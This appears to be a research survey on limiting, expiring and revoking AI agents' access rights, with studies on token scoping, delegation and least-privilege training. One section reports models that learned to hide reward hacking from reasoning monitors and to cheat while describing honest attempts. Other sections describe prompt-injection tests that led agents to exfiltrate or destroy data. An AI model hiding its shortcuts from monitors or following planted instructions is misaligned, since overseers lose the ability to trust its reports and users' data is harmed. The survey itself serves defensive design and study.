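Hospitals often can't wait for an approver, so many let staff override the normal controls on patient records in an emergency, a practice called "breaking the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual safeguards: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. The justification mainly gives the reviewer a statement to compare with what happened, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone at the time.

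But exceptions can become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves.

Many of the staff were probably treating the patients and found the ordinary procedure too slow, so these figures don't show dishonesty. But the volume makes later review difficult. An auditor who spent five minutes on each of 50,000 records would need more than 4,000 hours. A hospital would have to review a sample or use software to find suspicious cases, and most people who typed a reason could expect that nobody would read it.

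Agents could make this problem worse because they can submit far more requests than a clinician. An audit also can't deter an agent with the threat of losing a job or a professional licence, as it can a person. Logged reasons can still help a company find and correct an agent's faults, but they are a poor substitute for checking a risky request before approving it.

### How training could make reasons less reliable

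Training could also make an agent's reasons less informative. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty taught the model to discuss reward hacking less, but not to stop doing it.

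Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number also rose by 26%. It would then have taken about 46 shortcuts silently, up from about 11. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

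Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

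Marius Hobbhahn gives similar advice in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. In the reinforcement learning he describes, developers reward a model only for its actions and never look at its reasoning, because otherwise they might teach it to trick whoever grades the reasoning.

Reasoning can also become misleading even when nobody penalizes its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. In some runs, the researchers penalized the models for drifting from their original behaviour. Those models still cheated, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. In a follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, note that they had explicitly asked the models not to exploit weaknesses in the tasks.

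Rewarding an agent whenever an approver accepts its justification could have a similar effect, because the agent might learn to leave out anything that makes refusal more likely. In the sales request, it might first omit the useful admission that "the log alone may be enough". This is an inference, since Google penalized private reasoning and didn't study access requests, but the incentive looks much the same.

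Developers could unintentionally create some of this pressure by rewarding an agent for finishing tasks. If the agent needs approvals to finish them, this also indirectly rewards wording that gets approved. In Anthropic's design, the agent can't gain anything from its explanations because the reviewing model never reads them, but the agent could still learn which commands tend to pass.

A company that shows its approver the agent's reasons could check a random sample of them against independent records every month. If the approval rate rises while the share of accurate claims falls, the agent is probably getting better at persuading the approver.

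## How are rights made to expire, and what can revocation undo?

The owner of the orders table may approve 30 minutes of access, but the access ends on time only if the database checks whether the time is up. Ending it early is harder because notice of the withdrawal has to reach the database, and by then the agent may have copied data, queued more work or passed its rights to another agent.

### What a token contains

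If the sales-report agent receives its grant as a token, the one for the database might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it prevents or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The sales-report agent | Lets the database record which agent made each call |
| Audience | The sales database | Prevents use of the token at another service |
| Actions | Read | Prevents changes and deletions |
| Resources | The orders table | Prevents access to the salaries table |
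| Expiry | 10:30 | Prevents use after the half hour |
| Identifier | A unique number | Lets the issuer revoke this token and no other |

The job log belongs to a different service, so the agent needs a second token to read it.

The authorization server signs each token. When a call arrives, the database verifies the signature with the server's public key and confirms that the token is intended for this database and has not expired. It then checks that the token allows the requested action on the requested resource. The database can do all of this without contacting the server. If the agent changes the expiry time from 10:30 to 18:00, the signature no longer matches and the database rejects the token.

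An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies it from a log file can use it until 10:30. One remedy is to tie the token to a private key that the agent's software never sends. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) mentions two standard ways to do this. With mutual TLS, the software uses the key when it opens a connection. With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", it signs a new proof for each request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, the token, and a number that the service accepts only once.

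A stolen token is then useless without the key, and a copied proof doesn't work a second time. But neither method helps against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction sends the request through its own software, which signs it as usual.

### One bad request, four credentials

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, October 2026) measured how much protection the fields in a token provide. The experiment used five small open models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each run, a model read a planted instruction and chose its next action. Hagverdiyev then submitted that action with each of four credentials, resetting the test environment each time. In this method, called paired replay, the action stays the same across credentials, so any difference in the outcome comes from the credential.

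The models chose an action outside the task's limits in 2,054 of about 6,400 decisions:

| Credential | Lists actions and resources | Bound to a key | Out-of-scope actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token | No | No | 1,649 |
| Scoped token | Yes | No | 0 |
| Scoped token with DPoP | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Scoped limits checked by a separate policy program | Yes | No | 0 |

With the broad token, harmful actions ran in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The broad token had an expiry time too, but all 1,649 harmful actions ran before it expired, so a short lifetime can't replace a narrow scope.

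The zeros are unsurprising, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful if it ran despite being outside the task's limits, and a correctly programmed scope check blocks every action outside those limits. Hagverdiyev also supplied the limits for each task, so the experiment didn't test the difficult step of deriving them from a user's words. The main experiment couldn't show a benefit from key binding because nobody stole a token. The DPoP version responded correctly in all eight separate checks, which included a stolen token without its key and a reused proof.

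The study is more informative about whether enforcement disrupts agents' work. None of the credentials blocked a permitted request. After a refusal, the models either took a permitted action or stopped using tools in 54% to 100% of cases, depending mostly on the model. Hagverdiyev didn't measure whether they finished the task correctly. In a small additional test on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none with scoped ones, but the agents completed only five of the users' tasks with broad permissions and six with scoped ones.

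### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An agent can't leak a credential it never receives. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose that a separate program, the custodian, should hold the user's passwords and keys and perform approved operations for the agent. Suppose a coding agent wants to publish a change to a company's private code repository:

1. The agent proposes the exact operation, including the repository, an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may perform it.
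2. The user reads the proposal on a trusted device and signs it. The signature covers the operation and a random number that the custodian has just issued.
3. The custodian checks the signature and the expiry time, and makes sure that nobody has used the random number before.
4. The custodian unlocks the repository credential, publishes the change and returns only the result to the agent.

If planted text leads the agent to try to publish the code in a public repository instead, the new operation doesn't match the signature and the custodian refuses it. The user's approval also carries a key that the custodian needs to unlock the stored credential, so someone who steals the custodian's files gets only encrypted data.

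The protocol adds less than a millisecond of computing per call, not counting the time the user spends reading and signing. To avoid constant prompts, the user can approve unlimited use of a low-risk operation, such as reading an inbox, but this brings back a standing right until the approval expires. The custodian is also an attractive target for attackers, because the credential is briefly unprotected in its memory during each operation. Yu and colleagues rely on special hardware to protect it during that time.

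MiniScope also keeps the user's real credentials from the agent and gives it a session token instead. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope invalidates the token when the user revokes the authorization behind it. Approving scopes takes less of the user's time than signing each operation, but it lets a misled agent do more.

An intermediary also provides one place to stop an agent. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that creates a short-lived credential only when it is about to carry out an approved action. If someone revokes the approval before then, the broker doesn't create the credential, so the action doesn't happen.

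### Five ways for a right to end

A right can end in several ways, and each leaves a different amount of room for damage:

| The right ends | Example | Most that can happen first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a set time | At 10:30 | As many calls as the agent can make by then | A fast agent can do a lot in a short time |
| After a number of uses | After 20 reads | 20 reads | Someone must predict how many the task needs |
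| At a spending limit | After $200 | $200 of purchases | All agents on the task must share one total |
| With the task | When the agent reports the cause | Anything in scope until the task closes | Something must recognise that the task is over |
| By withdrawal | When the owner revokes it | Anything in scope until the services find out | Someone must notice a reason to revoke it |

Designers can combine use limits with time limits. A grant that ends after 20 reads or 30 minutes, whichever comes first, limits both how much a fast agent can read and how long a forgotten token stays valid.

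Ending rights with the task matters even when every call is legitimate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes "pointwise authorization", which concerns whether a call is permitted when the agent makes it, from "lifecycle least privilege", which concerns the rights an agent holds over the whole task. Once the sales agent has found the error, it no longer needs to read the log, but a token that lasts until 10:30 still allows it to.

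*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) ties access to both a time limit and a session. In its example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has an active session in the engineering department. Whenever the agent requests access, software checks a live record of the delegation and the session. The agent can view Bob's engineering folder only while both are active, so closing the session 20 minutes into the hour ends its access 40 minutes early.

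#### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent has a ten-minute token and makes five calls a second. After two minutes, the owner notices something wrong and revokes the token. The database checks only the signature and the expiry time, so it keeps accepting calls for the remaining eight minutes:

8 minutes × 60 seconds × 5 calls = 2,400 calls

The owner has done everything right, yet four-fifths of the token's possible calls are still available to the agent. Other designs would reduce this number:

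| Design | Calls possible after revocation |
|---|---|
| Ten-minute token, checked only for expiry | 2,400 |
| One-minute tokens that the agent must renew | Up to 300 |
| The database asks the issuer and reuses each answer for ten seconds | Up to 50 |
| The database asks the issuer about every call | Only those already past the check |
| A limit of 1,000 uses, of which the agent has made 600 | 400 |

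These counts assume that the issuer learns of the revocation immediately. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a more general budget:

calls after revocation = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the number of calls per second, TTL (time to live) is how long a service can rely on old information, and δ is the delay before notice of the revocation arrives. If that delay is two seconds in the third design, the agent could make up to 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 calls.

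*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) emphasises that when rights have a time limit, a faster agent can do more damage before they expire. At 50 calls a second, the original design would allow 24,000 calls after revocation. The limit of 1,000 uses would allow only 1,000 calls in total, however fast the agent works.

#### The cost of checking every call

Asking the issuer about every call nearly closes the gap, but each call has to wait for an answer. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, the waits for 3,000 calls would total one minute. In Hagverdiyev's tests, a request typically took about 2 milliseconds when the service checked the token itself and 14 to 24 milliseconds when it consulted a separate policy program on the same computer. Those tests didn't measure revocation, and the mix of requests affected the times, but they give an idea of the scale. The issuer also has to stay online, because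 a database that can't reach it must either refuse all calls or accept tokens that may have been revoked.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the delay from checking every call for revocation as acceptable in most cases. The alternative it considers is a token that the agent must renew about every five minutes. An agent making five calls a second could still make up to 1,500 calls after its token was revoked. Checking every call makes most sense for payments and deletions, where one call can do lasting harm, while an expiry check may be enough for reading public data.

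Designers can't always choose a shorter lifetime. The credentials in *Sovereign Execution Broker* last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, but Amazon's cloud service requires a minimum of 900 seconds. An agent making five calls a second could make 4,500 calls in that time, so the broker restricts each credential to the approved operation and resource.

### What revocation can stop

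Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed:

| Stage when someone revokes the grant | Effect of revocation | What else may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Blocks the operation, if the service checks for revocation | Nothing |
| Queued | Blocks it only if something checks the grant again before it runs | Cancel the queued job |
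| Sent, outcome unknown | Blocks another attempt, but the first may still succeed | Ask the service what happened |
| Completed | None | Reverse it with a new operation, where possible |

Queued work is easy to overlook when revoking an agent's access. Suppose an agent schedules a data export to run at 2 a.m. under the scheduler's own account. If the owner revokes the agent's token at 6 p.m., the export still runs because the scheduler doesn't need that token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that would record the token as closed but list the export as open until there is evidence that it can't continue. An administrator would then see that the export might still run despite the revocation.

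When the outcome of an action is unknown, the cause is usually a timeout. If an agent orders a printer and receives no reply, the shop may never have received the order, or it may have accepted the order and failed to send a confirmation. Revoking the grant prevents the agent from ordering again, but it doesn't cancel an order that went through, and someone still has to ask the shop whether one did.

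Revocation also can't take back information. If the sales agent has read the orders table, revoking its token prevents it from reading more rows, but the rows it has already read remain in the model's context and in any files the agent saved. A company can delete the files and stop the agent from sending data out, but neither measure recovers orders the agent has already emailed to someone outside the company.

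An agent may also have used its token to get another token for a sub-agent. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens doesn't require a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so whether revoking the first also revokes the second depends on the implementation. Vault, a widely used program for storing credentials, normally revokes a token's "children", the tokens created with it, when it revokes the token itself. But it also supports "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so stay valid when the token used to create them is revoked. A company needs to know which kind its agents create before it relies on revoking one token to revoke the rest.

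### Two agents and one purchase

Limits can also fail when an agent delegates work. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items.

A shared reservation prevents two purchasing agents from each ordering an item when the task allows only one. The system keeps a single record for the whole task, and that record starts with one item available. Before the first agent orders, the system checks that the item is available and reserves it for that agent. When the second agent tries to order, the system finds nothing available and blocks the order. The check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could pass the check before the item was reserved for either.

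A single agent can cause the same problem by retrying. If the shop's reply never arrives, the agent may order again and buy a second printer. Many services prevent this by giving each order an identifier that stays the same on every retry, so the shop recognises the duplicate and ignores it.

This works less well with language models, because a model may change its plan after a timeout. It might order a slightly different printer, split the order or go to another shop, any of which could create a new identifier. The reservation has to belong to the user's task rather than to a particular order, and the system should keep it until someone learns what happened to the first attempt. If that attempt failed, the user may have to wait unnecessarily, but releasing the reservation too early could mean paying for two printers.

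### Revoking one link between agents

In larger systems, several agents may delegate to the same assistant. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorize a shared assistant to look up customers, and the assistant passes this right to a search agent. If the scheduling agent then withdraws its delegation, the assistant and the search agent should keep their access, because the billing agent's authorization still stands.

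VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, represents delegations as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each delegation is an arrow, or edge, from one agent to another. Every right starts from a root, such as the user. When someone revokes edge e, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The first term is the set of agents connected to a root in graph G. The second is the set still connected after software removes e, the withdrawn delegation. The difference contains only agents whose every path from a root used e, and in this example it is empty.

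A simpler method would revoke the rights of the assistant and every agent below it, which would interrupt the billing agent's work. Another common method revokes the rights only of agents within one organisation. If the search agent belonged to a partner company and the billing agent had never authorized the assistant, the search agent would keep access it should have lost.

Software must also evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If the scheduling agent and the billing agent both withdraw, the assistant should lose access. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find a path through the other agent each time and revoke nothing.

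Liu and colleagues replayed withdrawals from 25 combinations of workflow and input, built with LangGraph, a tool for constructing agent systems. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent's access, while revoking everything below the withdrawn link removed it. This result follows from how the researchers defined the right answer. Such sharing appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations, but the researchers designed those workflows themselves, so this may not reflect how often it occurs in practice. They also found steps with more than one parent in 31 of 47 workflow graphs from open-source applications, though those graphs show the order of work, not grants of access.

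In VERA, one surviving authorization is enough to keep access. A company that requires two managers to agree would need a different rule. The graph must also keep permissions separate, since the billing agent's permission to look up customers shouldn't preserve a right to read salaries that came only from the scheduling agent. If the scheduling agent withdrew its authorization because someone had taken over the assistant, the company should revoke the assistant itself, whatever other authorizations it has. VERA calculates who should lose access but doesn't notify the services, so they may keep accepting calls until they are notified some other way.

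### Limits that last for a session

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes limits that follow an agent's work through a whole session, including work it delegates. A sub-agent's scope combines its parent's scope S₁ with the scope of its own role, S₂:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R, A and D are the permitted resources, actions and classes of data, and X is the set of forbidden combinations of actions. The sub-agent gets only what both its parent's scope and its role's scope permit, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. If its parent can read files and send mail, and its role allows reading and calculating, it can only read.

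The system also tracks budgets, such as those for irreversible actions, computing costs and delegations. A sub-agent starts with its parent's past use already counted, so delegating doesn't reset the budget. A high-impact action needs an approval token that works once, for that exact action in that session. The system must decide simultaneous requests one at a time, for the same reason that the purchasing agents need an indivisible reservation.

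To test the limits independently of the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into agents' runs on AgentDojo:

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Making other unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points when it refused the actions that needed approval. Protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of attempts succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list.

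The system tracks an agent's actions only within a single session. An agent could read a confidential file in one session, save a summary, and send the summary out in the next. Neither session contains the forbidden combination, so the system allows both, a gap Muruaga acknowledges. Short sessions help rights expire, but in this design they also erase the record needed to recognize later actions as suspicious. A company would have to keep that record with the data, for example by marking the summary as confidential.

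### How temporary rights become permanent

An expiry time does little good if users save their approvals for reuse. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures how ordinary approvals accumulate in coding agents. The researchers built up a history of harmless tasks, then measured what share of the future actions that initially needed approval would run without a prompt. With Goose, an open-source agent, a single task removed all the later prompts. With Codex and OpenCode, the share was only 11% to 12% after 64 tasks. The difference suggests that the design of the "always allow" option matters more than how long someone has used the agent.

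Many people have saved broad permissions. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code on the command line had, as of June, written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have nearly as permissive rules, for programs such as `python`. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who has written a rule has given Claude Code close to unlimited use of the shell. Anthropic also reported that 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

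These numbers come from Anthropic's usage data, in an article promoting the alternative to such rules. They count people who have saved a rule, not how often agents misuse one. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules without deleting them, so they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A rule that someone wrote for one afternoon's work can therefore still apply months later.

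Old sessions can preserve rights in the same way. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, couldn't revoke its access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but earlier ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when a user reopened them. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

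Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 research systems they reviewed, including AC4A and Progent, clearly allow users to change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of the six, one of them MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, which is little use to someone who wants to stop an agent partway through a long task. Two other systems adjust their policies based on what users allow or deny but give users no way to undo those adjustments.

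## Can agents be led to ask for less?

Limiting an agent's permissions to what its plan requires can still leave it with too much access if the plan is needlessly intrusive. In the sales-report example, MiniScope's solver could find the smallest set of permissions for the plan that uses an outside service, but that set would still include access to every sales table and the right to send company data elsewhere. The agent would have to choose a different plan to reduce access further.

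### Checking plans against the current grant

Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should look for an adequate plan within the rights it already has before it asks for more. It should search for a plan π that meets this condition:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, and Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that achieve it to at least a quality threshold q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set available under the current grant. Suppose G covers last night's log and the orders table:

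| Plan | Permissions required, A(π) | Within G? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Read the log, read the orders table | Yes |
| Outside service | Read the log, read every sales table, send data to the service | No |

If the local plan is likely to find the fault, the agent should follow it and ask for nothing. When several plans fit, Zhou and Zhang would compare how much each one exposes, what it costs and how much of the user's time it takes. When none fits, the agent can request a specific extension, ask the user to clarify the goal or offer a less complete result, such as a report that the run stopped partway for an unknown reason.

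Software can check whether the access a plan needs, A(π), lies within the agent's grant, G, but a model has to propose the plans and judge which are good enough. An agent that considered only plans that use the outside service would find none within its grant and would ask for far too much.

The condition also gives little protection if the grant is already broad. Suppose the agent has standing access to the whole sales database but must ask to read the log. Searching the database for clues then stays within the grant, although reading that one log would expose much less data.

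### Looking first, then asking

An agent often can't compare plans until it has seen some of the data. Choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out, so Zhou and Zhang propose staged access. The approver first allows limited exploration, the agent uses what it learns to plan, and it then submits a separate request for any further access.

For the sales report, the first stage could give the agent five minutes' access to the last 50 lines of the log. If those lines show that the exchange-rate table arrived empty, the agent can request that table by name without opening the orders. Meta's data previews serve a similar purpose, and a daily budget keeps many small previews from adding up to broad access.

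Parkinson and colleagues work through an example in their proposal for pricing access. A coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The agent has already read public comments, which are untrusted, so the multiplier starts at 1.5. It rises to 3 if the agent can also write to the public repository:

reading only: 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute

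reading and writing: (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute

The agent reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then requests write access. Six minutes later, it publishes the fix and gives up both rights. Holding both rights normally costs 12 units per minute, but a surcharge for repeated requests raises the rate to 14, so the whole task costs 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Taking both rights for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units.

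Most of that saving comes from giving the rights back early. If the second agent had also released everything after 12 minutes, it would have paid 144 units, so staging itself saves 51 units. Staging also cuts the time with write access from 12 minutes to six. The surcharge is meant to make bursts of requests expensive, but it also slightly discourages staging. Parkinson and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration and warn that agents might ignore the prices or save their budget by neglecting the task.

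### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

Agents often use more power than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can complete the task alone. Six of the eleven models tested turned to a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Temporary errors often triggered this. Each ordinary tool failed on the first call but would have worked on the second.

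In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added labels to the same tools. One task was to change an employee's manager. A tool that went through the normal personnel system had the label "write, cost 3/10", while one that wrote directly to the employee database had "administer, cost 8/10". The researchers also tried an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry tools at the same level after a failure. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

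| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the agent's use of powerful tools. It tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one anyway. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the agent to retry. Labels that gave irrelevant response times didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any of the eight models, so the information about privilege mattered, not just the extra text.

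A fall in the use of powerful tools can also mean that an agent has stopped working properly. When Llama-3.1-8B received the labels, its early use of powerful tools fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but the share of tasks it finished also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%. It often called tools that didn't exist. The irrelevant labels lowered its completion rate too, to 67.8%, so part of this drop came from simply adding text.

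Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 19.9% of the tasks even without labels. It usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but in an access-request system that would be a reasonable point to ask a person.

### Prudentia: planning around the rules

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that is shown the security rules its actions must satisfy. Prudentia builds on FIDES, an earlier system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES keeps untrusted text, such as the body of an email, in a variable that the agent can pass to tools without reading. If the agent opens the variable, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a person may have to approve later actions such as payments.

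An agent that doesn't know these rules may open an email unnecessarily and then need approval for the rest of the task. Prudentia's tool descriptions include the rules, much as DeputyBench's checklist listed the checks an agent had to make. Prudentia also instructs the agent to write down, before opening a variable, why it must open it and which calls will follow.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, for example, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

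Kolluri and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo, averaging five runs:

| Model | System | Tasks completed | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 53.2% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 73.2% | 59.4% | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
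| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals and completed about as many tasks. With GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, approvals tripled. Planning around the rules therefore seems to require a fairly capable model. It also raises the cost, which with GPT-4o was roughly four to six cents per task, about twice that of FIDES.

Prudentia needed no approvals in 84 test cases on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites. These tasks were easy to plan safely, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never needed to read the untrusted text.

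The approval counts include only tasks the agent completed, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every action in those tasks. Fewer approvals also don't mean narrower rights, because endorsing an email removes none of the agent's permissions. If the user endorses an email without noticing an instruction planted in it, the agent could follow that instruction without further approval.

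### Training a main agent to give narrower rights

Developers can also train agents to be more selective about access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) studies a main agent that divides work among sub-agents and decides which tools and files each one may use. Records of successful runs are poor training data for these decisions because they show which files a sub-agent opened but not which ones it needed.

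The researchers found better material in Agent Skills, packages of instructions and files that explain how to do a particular kind of work. They produced the training data in four steps:

1. A model turned each Skill into a task and a procedure that named the tools and files for every step.
2. A teacher agent followed the procedure, delegated steps and gave each sub-agent specific rights.
3. A judging model, which didn't see the procedure, checked the result and the use of rights. It passed 2,871 of 4,413 runs.
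4. The researchers removed the procedures and trained other models to imitate the remaining runs.

This is supervised fine-tuning, so there was no reward for granting less. The researchers tested the trained models on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing sub-agents. For a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

| | Before training | After training | Trained on runs made without the procedure |
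|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% | 38.3% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% | 53.5% |

Higher precision means that a smaller share of the access the main agent granted was unnecessary. In one task, the main agent had to check whether satellite images supported a reported boundary change. Before training, it gave the image analyst the whole image folder and three tools for finding and reading files. After training, it gave the analyst two images, a file describing them and one reading tool.

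Narrower rights didn't reduce task success, but they probably don't explain most of the improvement. When the teacher worked without the procedure, the trained model still completed 53.5% of tasks, even though its file permissions were hardly more precise than before. It is also unclear from the study whether the main agent would request less access for itself.

### Rewarding restraint

A reward for using less power has to make finishing the task more attractive than giving up. Yang and colleagues used roughly this scale, with small adjustments for efficiency:

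| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tried every ordinary tool but didn't finish with them alone | 0.3 |
| Stopped sooner, without using a powerful tool | 0.1 |
| Used a powerful tool too early | −1 |

After training, Qwen3-8B used powerful tools too early in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The model's scores on general tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure whether it still finished as many of the benchmark's tasks. The reward is also higher for using a powerful tool after three errors than for stopping early, which would teach the wrong behaviour to an agent that could ask a person instead.

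In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) also measured task completion. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,500 tasks and rewarded it for finishing, with a bonus for correctly passing a task to a person. The model lost reward if it exceeded the task's allowance for any of six kinds of power, such as changing data or reaching outside services.

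On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that finished without excess power rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, while the share that finished but used too much power fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from finishing more tasks, so the agent had not learned to give up.

But the restraint didn't transfer well. On ToolPrivBench, the original and trained models both used powerful tools too early about 45% of the time when given no instruction about privilege. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them in the benchmark's style, the rate fell to 38%, and the model completed more scenarios than before. Two other training runs with different random seeds reached only about 86% on a smaller test where the selected run reached 97.6%.

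### Rights already held, and plans that don't compare

A penalty on requests could lead an agent to abandon work or to rely on broad rights it already has. The studies cover these risks unevenly:

| Study | Finishing the work | Relying on rights already held | Asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolluri and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Counted approvals, assuming a person agreed |
| Parkinson and colleagues, on tool labels | Measured | Measured, since every tool was available | Agents had no way to ask |
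| Tu and Tu | Measured | Measured as power beyond the task's allowance | Rewarded passing suitable tasks to a person |
| *From Procedures to Permissions* | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these studies made an agent choose between requesting a narrow right and using a broad one it already held. An agent trained to avoid requests could choose badly in that situation. In the sales database example, it might search the whole database, which it can already do, instead of asking for the log.

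Some plans also can't be clearly ranked by how much access they need. Suppose one plan reads every sales table but keeps the data inside the company, while another reads only the job log but sends it to an outside service. Neither set of permissions contains the other. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping both plans and stating the trade-off.

The experiments didn't test such choices. Tu and Tu record six kinds of power separately, but their reward combines them into one penalty using weights they chose by hand. The tool labels similarly combine everything into one penalty from 1 to 10. Using a single number means deciding in advance how much internal reading is as bad as one disclosure to an outsider. A company rule that logs must stay on its own systems would settle this case. Without such a rule, the data's owner should see both plans before the agent requests access for either.
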